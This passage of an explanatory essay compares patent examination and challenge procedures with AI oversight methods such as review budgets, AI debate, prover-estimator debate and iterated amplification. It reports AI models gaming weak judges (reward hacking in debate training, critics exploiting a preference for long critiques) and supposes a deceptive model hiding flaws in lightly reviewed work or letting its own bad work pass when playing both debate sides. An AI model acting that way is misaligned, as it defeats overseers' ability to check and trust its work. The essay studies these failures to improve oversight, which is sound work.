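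Examiners get full credit for each application in a large family, so they have more time for related applications than for unrelated ones. Tu and Lemley found that examiners often copied and pasted despite the extra time. In 54 percent of the invalidated patents whose files Tu and Lemley could read, the rejections and replies were identical or nearly identical to those in a related application. Examiners had found only 44 of the 383 documents that courts later used to invalidate patents as obvious.

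The two studies measured different things, although Tu and Lemley say their finding directly contradicts Frakes and Wasserman's. Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners as their hours changed. Tu and Lemley looked at what examiners did with credit for repetitive work, so they can't say how much worse those examiners would have done with less credit. Their finding does show that an office can pay for extra hours without getting extra searching. They propose that applicants declare in advance which patents they intend to list in the Orange Book, and that three senior examiners review those as a team. They expect the team to cost little more, since the office already pays several times over for copied work.

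### A review budget for AI

AI oversight raises the same question of how much checking to buy. Shlegeris (2024), an AI safety researcher, argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that people think too much about AI actions that no human could ever understand. He thinks the more central problem is that AI systems take a great many actions that a human could understand with enough time, and reviewing them all that thoroughly would cost too much. A company has to set a review budget for each action, and that budget determines how subtle a problem its reviewers can find. Better oversight methods would let them find subtler problems for the same money.

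Suppose a developer trains an AI system on experts' judgements of its programs and has 1,000 hours of expert time. The experts could spend six minutes on each of 10,000 programs or ten hours on each of 100. Shlegeris points out that if more capable models learn more from each judgement, the second plan might be better. He also distinguishes having too few judgements from getting them too late. An agent that waits a day for approval may be of little use even if the approval takes little expert time. The patent office has both problems, a shortage of hours and a long backlog.

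The main objection is that some work is too hard for the reviewer, however long he spends on it. The non-experts who struggled with *GPQA* are a small example. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* treats oversight as a game between players of unequal ability and estimates how the overseer's chance of success depends on the gap in ability. According to a summary by IAIFI, an AI research institute, the success rate was 51.7 percent in a debate game but only 10 percent when the overseer audited code. These games were played between language models, so they don't show how much a human would gain from another week of review.

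Shlegeris accepts that some actions would be too subtle to oversee even if a project spent its whole budget on reviewing one of them. He expects early dangerous AI systems to be only somewhat smarter than people, so enough spending on review would detect their worst actions. This forecast could be right for a payment program but wrong for a new branch of mathematics.

Suppose, in the earlier arithmetic, that 20 percent of bad drug applications have flaws the examiner can never see. The rule then gives 152 hours of review instead of 157, but 20 percent of the bad applications get through instead of almost none. Even after a thorough review, the average loss is about $1.2 million per application. The rule for when to stop reviewing therefore doesn't settle whether to accept the work. If reviewers have stopped finding anything and the remaining risk is still too high, the company should refuse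 the work or find another way to check it.

A company can find out which situation it is in by running the experiment with planted bugs and varied review times. If reviewers find a larger share of the bugs each time the limit goes up, the company should pay for more time. If the share levels off at 60 percent, more time won't help. Planted bugs may be easier to find than real ones, so the experiment is likely to overstate the share of real bugs that reviewers catch.

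### Can AI oversight wait for a second look?

If Lemley's advice carried over to AI, a company could save a great deal of reviewing by checking every output briefly and returning to the few that turned out to matter. The following paragraphs apply his premises to cases he never considered.

He relied on important patents being identified later, usually when the owner asks somebody for money. Some important AI work can also be identified later. A company can record which AI-written functions its other programs come to depend on, and review a function again when it moves from an experiment into the payment system. But a careless line in a minor script can expose a password, and nobody will notice that the script was important until a thief uses the password. In such cases the company has to judge the stakes beforehand by what the program can access. A script with access to customer records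 deserves more review than one that draws charts, even if both are twenty lines long.

A patent often does no harm until its owner enforces it, though drug patents are an exception. The same is true of some AI work. A flawed market analysis does no harm until somebody acts on it, so a manager can postpone a thorough check until then. But an agent that sends a wrong payment or deletes a database does the damage before a second reviewer can check its work. For these actions a later check has no effect on *L*, so the whole review has to happen before the agent acts.

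A company accused of infringing a patent knows about the patent and has money at stake, yet Farrell and Merges thought it would often not contest the patent. People harmed by an AI system's mistake may not even know it happened. If a model wrongly ranks a job applicant low, she just doesn't hear back. If it writes insecure code, the outsider with the strongest reason to look for the flaw may be a criminal. A company that plans to rely on second reviews therefore has to pay for them, for example by offering rewards for reported flaws or hiring engineers only to look for them. It should also hide the first reviewer's approval from the second, so that the second doesn't presume the work is sound the way courts presume a patent is valid.

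Allocating review by stakes has a weakness. If reviewers always hurry through scripts that draw charts, training can reward a model for careless work on them, and a deceptive model could hide something in them. The company can reduce this risk by including some low-stakes outputs in its random audits. Spending ten hours on one chart script in every 200 adds only three minutes per script to the average review time.

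## Adversarial challenge and AI debate

An examiner with a bigger budget would still have to find an application's flaws alone, because in ordinary examination the applicant's lawyer argues for the patent and nobody argues against it. Competitors have the best reason to look for prior art like the 1931 walking stick, since a bad patent would cost them money, but they take no part. The examiner has to both make the case against the patent and judge it.

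AI debate would give the overseer an opponent to listen to, as an inter partes review does once the office has granted a patent.

### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems through debate on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge picks as the winner whichever gave the most true, useful information, and training makes each system more likely to argue in ways that win. After training, Alice can answer questions without a debate.

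Suppose Alice argues that the lighted walking stick deserves a patent. Bob disagrees and cites the 1931 stick. Alice replies that the 1931 stick has no pressure switch in the tip, so Bob produces the patent for the children's shoe. Alice says that no designer of walking sticks would have looked at shoes, and Bob quotes an old trade magazine that recommends shoe switches for canes. The judge would have needed 20 hours to research the original question, but now he only has to read one paragraph of a magazine.

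The debate follows a single line of argument, which works only if both debaters play well. If Alice had a better reply than the one about shoes, she would have used it, so her defeat on this line is evidence that she would have lost on other lines too. Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," and say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

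Their clearest example of a narrowing dispute is counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are 173 prime numbers below 1,024, when there are 172. She has to split her total, and says 97 are below 512 and 76 are above. The second figure should be 75, so Bob disputes that half. She splits it again, and he again picks the half with the mistake. After ten splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. For the primes below a billion, thirty splits would be enough.

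Irving and colleagues also proved a result in complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they need. They treated the judge as a program that can make only quick checks. If one system offers an answer and the judge checks it, the judge can settle any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check once found, such as sudoku. With a debate of many rounds, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out who wins from a given position in a game of Go with a limit on turns.

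The judge also has to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a calculation made up of simple yes-or-no steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob means and checks it against the two earlier results that feed into it. If the calculation has *s* steps, he has to read at most

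> log₂(*s*) + 3

bits. For a calculation with a million steps this comes to 23 bits, slightly less than a computer normally uses to store the word "yes".

Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistake on the small question left at the end. Real debaters and judges meet none of these conditions. Irving and colleagues call their theorem an analogy, and they worry that people may judge an argument by what they already believe.

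"AI Safety via Debate" reports one formal experiment, which used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels that they chose to reveal. The honest program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. When the dishonest program had to name its false digit beforehand, the judge picked the true digit 88.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.4 percent when it saw six random pixels. The honest program won only 74.4 percent of the time when its opponent could change its answer during the debate. Patent applicants who rewrite their claims after seeing the examiner's objections have a similar advantage.

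### Flaws that nobody can find

In the debate about primes, Bob wins only if he can tell which half contains the mistake. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debate with people arguing about physics problems and found that the honest side often couldn't locate the mistake. A dishonest debater could build a long argument that both sides knew was flawed, but neither could say where. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

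Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that it has factors, but finding them would take far more computing power than either debater has. Suppose Alice claims that it has none. She picks a number *X* and says that there is no factor below *X* and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he can't tell which without factoring the number. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he chose in the same way. Almost every range small enough for the judge to check contains no factor, so the check will probably support Alice.

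A judge could learn to distrust this particular trick, but the physics debates produced arguments of the same kind that looked just like honest ones. Honest arguments can be long too, and a dishonest opponent can always claim there is a mistake in them somewhere. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1 percent chance of finding it.

One way around the problem is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge, as in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). An honest debater then needs only a realistic amount of computing power. But for a large program, Alice would have to document why every piece of the code works, and debate was meant to avoid that sort of work.

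Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead make Bob's job easier. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice splits her claim into a few smaller claims that together support it.
2. Bob estimates how likely the smaller claims are to be true, separately and together.
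3. Alice picks one of them and says whether his estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They split that claim in turn, and continue until a person can judge what is left.

Alice earns a reward in each round if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, and a larger error earns her more. Suppose she splits the numbers that might divide RSA-2048 into five ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob doesn't know where the smaller factor is, so he gives each range a 20 percent chance of containing it. His estimates still imply that her claim is false, because the factor has to be in one of the five. If she picks a range without it, he was off by only 20 points. When she splits that range into five, he gives each part 4 percent, and so on. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't reliably pick an estimate that is badly wrong, and she earns almost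 nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can win on average against a false claim with not much more computing power than Alice uses, even if neither can find the flaw. They also prove that Alice can win with a true claim, provided that she knows the answer to every smaller claim and that her argument is stable. Stability means that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each part has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, then

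> chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

where a low *ρ* means a stable argument. In their example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most of them do. Here *ρ* is 4, so if each of those favourable studies has at most a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20 percent chance. For a chain of 100 steps that must all hold, *ρ* is 100, and a 1 percent doubt about each step could be enough to sink the conclusion.

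The method therefore rejects some correct arguments, such as long chains in which every step matters. It is like a patent office that wrongly rejects more applications so that it wrongly grants fewer. The computation Bob needs also grows roughly eightfold with each extra part, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. Three of the researchers found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, but nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

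### Experiments with human and AI judges

Most experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and nobody contradicts it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the history of debate experiments. In the first tests, in 2022, short debates about long texts did not make judges more accurate. Debate beat consultancy in 2023, when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In 2024, one team got good results with AI debaters and texts hidden from the judge, while another let the judge see everything and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

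Some of debate's early success may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge couldn't see. Giving a judge new evidence is useful, and it is much of what a patent challenger does, but success of this kind doesn't show that debate helps a judge who has all the evidence and can't understand it.

In an experiment reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percent, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 percent.

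Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people. Each judge chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The questions were designed so that about half the judges would start with a false general belief, for example, that supersonic airliners never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy made no significant difference. The gain from debate is large, but judges were still wrong about 42 percent of the time after reading it, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

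AI judges, which started out far more accurate, benefited less. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though this drop could be chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates when debate works. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, another copy of it argued for or against the solution, and a weaker model judged. All the models could see the problem and the solution. In three of five model pairings, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, it made no difference.

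In the successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked its objections. In the failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once there was a critic, summarising the objections as if they were testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The gains came mostly from accepting fewer bad solutions, and wrongly accepting is also the error that hurried patent examiners make. Judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the bad solutions and rejected about as many good ones as before. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

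These experiments used finished models, but the original proposal was about training them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI provides the ratings.) With only the judge, the model learned to fool it, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that earned whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer in this version.

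Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with debate and 72.6 percent without. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 percent. With debate, accuracy also held up after the peak, which matters more than the 2-point gain because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training. An even weaker judge was easier to fool, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this. Extra rounds of debate may therefore matter in training, even though Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from them in finished models.

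The critic also learned to exploit the judge, which favoured long critiques. In early runs its critiques kept getting longer, and it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to penalise critiques that exceeded a set limit of 150 words or fewer, much as the patent office now charges for long lists of prior art. They think that without such restrictions, the players in a debate will probably end up exploiting the judge. The limits also have a drawback, because some real flaws take more than 150 words to explain.

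### When a patent meets an opponent

In an inter partes review, the challenger files a petition that names the disputed claims and the prior art against them. The patent's owner can respond, and the office then decides whether to hear the case, a step called institution. To get past this step, the challenger has to show a reasonable likelihood of winning. At trial, the challenger wins by showing that a claim is more likely invalid than not, which is an easier standard to meet than the "clear and convincing" standard in court. A review can also cost less than a lawsuit, according to GAO.

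From October 2024 to June 2025, the outcomes for 15,523 challenged claims were as follows, according to USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics FY 25 Q3 Outcome Roundup*. (PTAB is the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, and the figures include a few cases of a similar procedure for new patents.)

| Outcome | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The office refused to hear the challenge | 4,987 | 32% |
| The case ended without a ruling on the claim, for instance because the parties settled | 4,774 | 31% |
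| Judges found the claim unpatentable | 3,607 | 23% |
| Judges upheld the claim | 1,150 | 7% |
| The owner gave the claim up | 836 | 5% |
| The office dismissed the case | 169 | 1% |

The rate at which challenged claims fail depends on which claims are counted, so both sides of the patent debate can cite a figure that supports them. The 3,607 claims that lost are 23 percent of all the challenged claims, 44 percent of those in cases that the office agreed to hear, and 76 percent of those that the judges ruled on. Mondaq's *IPR and PGR Statistics for Final Written Decisions* reports a similar long-run average for the last figure, about 74 percent. But the judges upheld only 7 percent of the challenged claims, so without assumptions about the claims they never ruled on, the share that deserved to fail could be anywhere from 23 to 93 percent.

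These figures are an even poorer guide to patents that nobody challenges. Fewer than 1 percent of patents come before the board, and companies pick the ones that threaten them and look weak. Two-thirds of the petitions in fiscal 2025 concerned electrical and computer patents, according to USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics 2025 End of Year Outcome Roundup* (2025). About a third of the patents in cases that ended in fiscal 2023 lost some or all of the disputed claims, but as with lawsuits, that rate can't be applied to patents in general.

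The USPTO's study of overturned patents showed that challengers find evidence that examiners miss. The study suggested that examiners had probably missed the decisive documents because they weren't familiar with new technologies and the words for them. But challengers also have far more hours to search, so we can't tell how much of their success comes from trying to defeat the patent and how much from having more time. The USPTO could find out by giving one group of specialists 200 hours to assess a sample of patents neutrally and another group 200 hours to attack the same patents.

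Opposition can also come earlier. The European Patent Office lets anybody oppose a patent within nine months of its grant, before companies have spent years working around it. But hardly anyone knows by then which patents will matter, so a competitor may not think a challenge is worth the expense.

Outsiders can also help before the grant. In Peer-to-Patent, a pilot that began in 2007, volunteers searched for prior art against applications whose owners had agreed to take part, and sent what they found to the examiner. US law now lets anyone submit documents about a published application within a limited period. But submitters don't take part in the argument that follows, so they can't answer the applicant's reply. A competitor with a damaging document may prefer to save it for court, where it could carry more weight if the examiner never considered it.

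In *Ending the Patenting Monopoly*, Abramowicz and Duffy (2009) suggested rewarding private parties for challenging bad patents, to give people stronger reasons to find them. They also proposed letting private firms examine applications, with the government thoroughly checking a random sample of the approvals and fining the firm for each invalid patent. They pointed out that there was no evidence that the patent office punished examiners when patents they had approved later failed in court. In a debate, by contrast, every verdict penalizes the losing side.

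### The fight over refusals since 2025

In 2025 the USPTO began to refuse many more patent challenges. In February the acting director, Coke Morgan Stewart, withdrew 2022 guidance that had reduced refusals on grounds other than the merits. In March Stewart took charge of such refusals and added grounds for them, including that a patent had been in force long enough for people to have "settled expectations" about it. The share of petitions that the office accepted fell from 68 percent in the first quarter to 23 percent in the third, according to *PTAB Institution Rates Dropped in 2025 Amid Discretionary Denial Expansion* by RPX, a company that helps others manage patent risks.

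Squires, who became director that September, took over all decisions on whether to hear a case. The office also proposed a rule that would mostly limit reviews to claims that nobody had yet challenged in litigation, as Fish & Richardson's *Post-Grant Report* describes. The acceptance rate recovered only to 37 percent in October and November, according to Mondaq's *PTAB Statistics Through Two Months of FY 2026*. Companies reacted by filing 44 percent fewer petitions in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, according to RPX's *AIA Review Petitions Plummeted in Q4 Following Changes Limiting IPR*.

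Supporters of the limits say that owners have to defend the same patent repeatedly. C4IP's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026), a presentation from an advocacy group for stronger patents, says that 54 percent of petitions are one of several against the same patent. Winning one case doesn't protect the owner from the next challenger, because the result binds only the company that lost and its close associates. If judges wrongly cancel a sound patent 10 percent of the time, and each case is independent, a sound patent challenged four times has a 34 percent chance of being cancelled. A small company may also run out of money before the challenges end.

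C4IP also objects that in more than 80 percent of reviews the challenger is attacking the same patent in court, so the owner has to argue about the same documents twice under different standards of proof. This is a real expense, but companies rarely have a reason to attack a patent until somebody sues them over it, so we would expect a high overlap even if every challenge were justified.

One argument against the limits is that an examiner with 20 hours may never see the decisive document. If he didn't see it, refusing a petition leaves his mistake in place, and the accused company has to go to court, where a challenge usually costs more and is harder to win. The "settled expectations" ground seems especially hard to defend, because a company may first hear of a ten-year-old patent when the owner sues. Restricting repeated petitions by the same challenger would deal with harassment more directly.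 Several members of Congress were concerned enough to question whether the office should keep its full power to set fees, according to Law360's *USPTO Policies Spur Reps To Float Conditions On Fee Power*.

The office appears to have become less strict since then. Squires and Duffy (2026) report in *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB* that it refused about 60 percent of petitions on discretionary grounds in June 2025 but only 15 percent in September 2026. (Duffy, who co-wrote the 2009 article, is now the office's general counsel.) They say challengers have adapted to the new policy. If so, part of the fall may come from companies no longer filing petitions they expect the office to refuse, in which case the 15 percent understates how many challenges the policy prevents.

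Since 16 November 2026, judges have again decided whether a challenge is strong enough to hear, once it has passed the director's review. Squires had taken this decision away from them partly because people suspected them of accepting cases to give themselves work. He now says the suspicion had no basis. A new panel will conduct each trial, so that the judges who thought a challenge looked promising don't also decide whether it succeeds.

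The proposed rule was still not final a year after the office published it. *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes* (McDermott, 2026) reports that a group of patent owners is pressing for its adoption. A White House agency is reviewing the rule and has held dozens of meetings with supporters and opponents, according to Law360's *USPTO Plan To Limit AIA Reviews Is In White House's Hands*.

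### Patent challengers and AI debaters

Adversarial challenge protects an overseer only if an opponent exists, gains by winning, has roughly the same resources as the other side, and knows something the other side missed or withheld. The comparison below is an inference, since none of the debate experiments involved patents.

| Condition | Patent challenges | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent exists | For fewer than 1 percent of patents | For every answer, if the developer pays for the computing |
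| The opponent gains by winning | Partly, because rivals share the benefit and the parties can settle | Yes, if one side's gain is the other's loss |
| Resources are similar | Often not, as when a small company faces a large one | Yes, if both sides are copies of one model |
| The opponent has different knowledge | Usually, through its own engineers, files and searchers | Often not, if both sides are copies of one model |

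AI developers have a clear advantage in the first two conditions. The weak incentives to challenge that worried Farrell and Merges don't matter if the developer assigns an opponent to every answer. Patent opponents also settle often, in 26 to 32 percent of concluded cases each year from fiscal 2022 to 2025, according to the USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics December 2025*. A settlement can suit both sides because the owner keeps the patent and the challenger gets a cheap licence, while everyone else goes on paying. In the training that Kenton and colleagues used, a solver that earned 0.75 left the critic with 0.25, so no deal within a single debate could benefit both.

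This protection may not hold for a model with aims beyond the reward in each debate. If such a model plays both sides, it could let its own bad work pass unchallenged. Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing this. They prompted the model to be misaligned, and training by debate still made it more accurate. But prompting is a poor test of how a model that has learned to hide its aims would behave.

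Shared blind spots are a more ordinary danger. A rival company's engineers may remember selling the 1931 walking stick. But if Alice and Bob are copies of one model and neither has heard of it, Bob has no good objection and Alice wins easily. Assigning Bob to oppose her doesn't fully solve the problem. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tested models on questions with no agreed answer and found that they argue better for positions they believe. If the same is true of factual questions, a false belief that both copies share will make the side arguing for the truth less convincing.

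Patent cases are fairly good evidence for one of debate's assumptions, that a motivated opponent can find flaws that a lone reviewer missed. They are weaker evidence for another, that a dispute narrows to something a judge can check. Reviews do narrow to particular claims and documents, but the judges take up to a year over them and still have to decide what would have been obvious to someone else. Cancellation rates don't show that the judges are right, because there are no known correct answers to compare their decisions with. Patent cases also can't test whether training by debate makes a system honest, because losing a case does little to change how a lawyer approaches the next one.

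They also offer little evidence about obfuscated arguments. A challenger who finds the right document can show it to the judges, and one who can't find it seldom brings a case. The closest match is the examiner with a gut feeling that he can't prove. Under prover-estimator debate, he could say that there is a 30 percent chance that somebody has already put a contact switch in a cane, and the applicant would have to show that the estimate was too high. The examiner would no longer lose just because he couldn't find the document, but some honest applicants would lose because they couldn't prove that no such document exists.

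A company that wants an AI critic to attack AI-written code can check most of these conditions before relying on the critic. It can plant bugs in some programs and have reviewers judge the programs without a critic, with a copy of the model that wrote the code as the critic, and with a critic from another developer. If the other developer's critic finds bugs that the copy misses, the copy shares a blind spot with the model that wrote the code. The company should also record how often reviewers run their own tests. If they stop testing once they have a critic, they will miss every bug that the critic misses.

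## Layers of reviewers and recursive oversight

Few patents face an opponent, so the patent office relies mainly on checks by its own staff. A colleague who reads an examiner's decision can catch what he missed if she reads the right decisions and can see something he couldn't. Recursive oversight also combines many checks, but its proponents want to use them to judge work too long or difficult for any single overseer.

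### Who checks an examiner

When a junior examiner drafts an office action, a primary examiner has to approve it. Primary examiners can sign their own actions without approval, but a supervisor reads at least two of each primary examiner's actions every quarter, looking for a "clear error", meaning a decision that no examiner could reasonably have made at the time.

A separate quality office audits a random sample of actions, and its managers recheck some of its reviewers' findings, which an official described to GAO as "checking the checkers". Five people could look at a junior examiner's decision, but supervisors review about 6 percent of actions and the quality office about 1 percent, so roughly 93 percent of a primary examiner's decisions go out without a second reader.

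### An error in every review

Supervisors don't have to pick the actions they review at random. One examiner told GAO that his supervisor lets examiners choose which actions to submit, so he takes care over those. Supervisors also don't have to count every error they find. Officials who had done these reviews said that they usually coach an examiner the first time or two he makes an error, and charge him with it only if he repeats it. The office counts five errors in one action as one error.

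The office then calculates the examiner's error rate as

> reviews that found an error / all actions the examiner issued that year

An average examiner issues about 140 actions a year, and about half of primary examiners get exactly eight reviews. If reviewers find an error in all eight, the error rate is 8/140, or 5.7 percent, which is within the 6.49 percent limit for a passing grade. An examiner with nine errors in nine reviews would also pass. Failing would take ten errors, and fewer than 20 percent of examiners get that many reviews in a year.

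Under this formula, an action counts as correct if the supervisor didn't read it. The formula also rewards speed, because an examiner with eight errors can lower his error rate from 5.7 to 4 percent by issuing 200 actions instead of 140.

Dividing by the number of reviews would be better, but eight reviews are too few to judge one person. Suppose 16 percent of an examiner's actions are faulty, in line with the 84 percent compliance the quality office finds overall. That examiner would have a one in four chance of having no faulty actions among eight reviewed at random. A much better examiner, with only 5 percent faulty, would have a one in three chance of at least one bad review. A supervisor who wanted a fair rating would have to do more reviews or combine several years of them.

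In fiscal 2023, about 84 percent of examiners received one of the top two quality ratings, which are supposed to indicate unusually good work. The office had made those ratings easier to earn the year before. A supervisor can coach an examiner and still record the error, though coaching may well teach the examiner more than a recorded error does, as officials argue. The office agreed with GAO's recommendation and said it would reconsider its guidelines for supervisors.

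### Rechecking only the bad news

The quality office samples at random, so examiners can't choose what its reviewers see. According to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, the reviewer's supervisor, the examiner's supervisor and a quality specialist in the technology center all review any finding of legal error. If the center disputes the finding, up to five more reviews can follow. But a finding of no error requires no further review. Such findings made up about 82 percent of the total in fiscal 2021 to 2023, and the quality office had no evidence that supervisors had rechecked any of them.

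Rechecking only the errors that a reviewer reports can make the office's figures less accurate, even if every correction is right. Suppose 20 of 100 actions are faulty. A reviewer misses 4 of those and wrongly faults 4 good ones, so he reports 20 errors, which is the true number. His superiors recheck the 20 and correctly withdraw the 4 false alarms. The office now reports only 16 errors, because nobody looked for the 4 he missed.

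One-sided checking also gives reviewers a reason to be lenient, since a reviewer who reports no error avoids those rechecks. The quality office's procedure for finding lenient reviewers could not work. It selected anyone whose rate of reported errors was more than three standard deviations from the average, and the Inspector General found that a reviewer would have had to report a negative number of errors to be selected for leniency. For example, if reviewers report errors in 11 percent of actions on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points (an invented figure), the lower limit is minus 1 percent.

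Eight of the 62 reviewers reported unusually low error rates in at least two of the three years, and the office audited none of them. One found obviousness errors in only 3 of 231 actions; at the average rate, he would have found about 25. Reviewers specialise in particular technologies, so the examiners he reviewed might have been unusually good. Rechecking a few dozen of his approvals would have shown whether they were or whether he was missing errors.

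The Inspector General's sample of continuing applications showed that even a confirmed error isn't always corrected. The office's computer system holds an allowance if the quality office has found that it breaks one of the four legal requirements, but any manager in the technology center can release it without fixing the error.

### A second reader for business methods

In 2000, after critics complained about weak patents on ways of doing business, the office began requiring a second examiner to review business-method applications that the first had decided to allow. Staff called this the "second pair of eyes". Meurer (2009) reports in *Patent Examination Priorities* that the Federal Trade Commission praised the practice and recommended expanding it.

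The office reported that the grant rate for business methods fell from 45 percent in 2001 to 20 percent by the middle of 2007. The second reader probably contributed, but the office had also brought in industry specialists and made examiners search a fixed list of databases. A lower grant rate also doesn't show that the additional rejections were correct. IPWatchdog's *Second Pair of Eyes Fails Innovation in the US* (2009) blames the program for "extraordinary delays" and for keeping grants very low in a commercially important field.

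Requiring a second approval reduces wrong grants but increases wrong rejections. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 applications are bad, and an examiner grants 20 percent of the bad ones and 90 percent of the good ones. He issues 60 wrong grants and 70 wrong rejections. If a second examiner with the same error rates independently reviews his allowances, wrong grants fall to 12 and wrong rejections rise to 133. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong grant is than a wrong rejection.

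The office extended the second look to all technologies in May 2005. According to Inventors Digest's *What is the intent of the “Second Pair of Eyes” practice*, the office said that the error rate in allowed applications fell from 5.3 percent in fiscal 2004 to 4.6 percent in 2005 and kept falling for three more years. The first drop lowered the error rate by only about an eighth, but the new reviews covered less than half of that fiscal year. Without a comparison group of applications that didn't get a second look, we can't tell how much of the decline came from the program.

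Meurer notes that a second look uses time that examiners could spend on the backlog. The patent office said that each second look took about an hour for business methods. At that rate, second looks at all 365,000 patents in a year would take as much time as examining about 18,000 applications. This is relatively little time, but a second reviewer with an hour can't repeat a search that took the first examiner eight or ten hours.

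### What another layer adds

If each of *k* reviewers independently misses a share *m* of flaws, the share that gets past all of them is

> *m*ᵏ

If reviewers miss flaws independently and *m* is 20 percent, one reviewer lets through 200 of 1,000 flawed applications, two let through 40 and three let through 8. But their misses are rarely independent. If a junior examiner allows the lighted walking stick because he never found the children's shoe, the allowance will look sound to anyone who reads only the file.

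Let *v* be the share of flaws that no reviewer can see, and *u* the share of the remaining flaws that each reviewer misses. The share that gets through is then

> *v* + (1 − *v*)*u*ᵏ

In the last column of the table, no reviewer can see 100 of the 1,000 flaws, and each reviewer misses one in nine of the other 900. (All these rates are invented.) Each reviewer still misses 200 flaws in total, so testing only one reviewer would not distinguish the two cases.

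| Layers of review | Flaws that get through if reviewers miss things independently | Flaws that get through if 100 are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 40 | 111 |
| 3 | 8 | 101 |
| 4 | 2 | 100 |

When reviewers share a blind spot, a second layer of review is still useful, but a third and fourth add almost nothing. A patent office would then gain more from one reviewer who runs a new search than from two more who read the same file.

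A company can find out which case applies by planting flaws and having both reviewers check all the work. The second reviewer catches 160 of the 200 flaws that the first missed in the independent case, but only 89 in the other.

Reviewers may also become less careful because they know that somebody else will check. If two reviewers would each miss 20 percent of flaws when working alone but 50 percent when relying on each other, 250 out of 1,000 flaws would get past both of them. One reviewer working alone would miss 200.

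### Splitting a judgement into parts

Each layer at the patent office reconsiders the same decision. Iterated amplification instead divides a question that is too big for one person, as Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed. It trains an AI agent in repeated rounds:

1. A person takes a question and breaks it into smaller ones.
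2. Copies of the current agent answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Training teaches the agent to give that combined answer directly, and the next round begins with the improved agent.

Suppose a person can check ten pages of a design document for risks, and she is training an AI agent to do the same. At first the agent can't help, so she works alone and it learns to check ten pages as she does. She can then give ten copies of the agent ten pages each and combine their reports, and the agent learns to check 100 pages. Another round brings it to 1,000 pages, though she never has to read more than a few at a time. To save her labour, a second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers, and does most of that work during training.

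Christiano and colleagues tried this on five artificial tasks. In one, the agent saw a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and had to say where an item would be after up to 64 shuffles. A natural split is to ask where the item is after 32 shuffles, then where an item starting there would be after 32 more. The agent learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions and combine answers, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

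The experiment used a hand-written program to split the questions and involved no humans. So it shows that the training can work when a good way of splitting questions is known, but not that people can find one for messy problems. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this.

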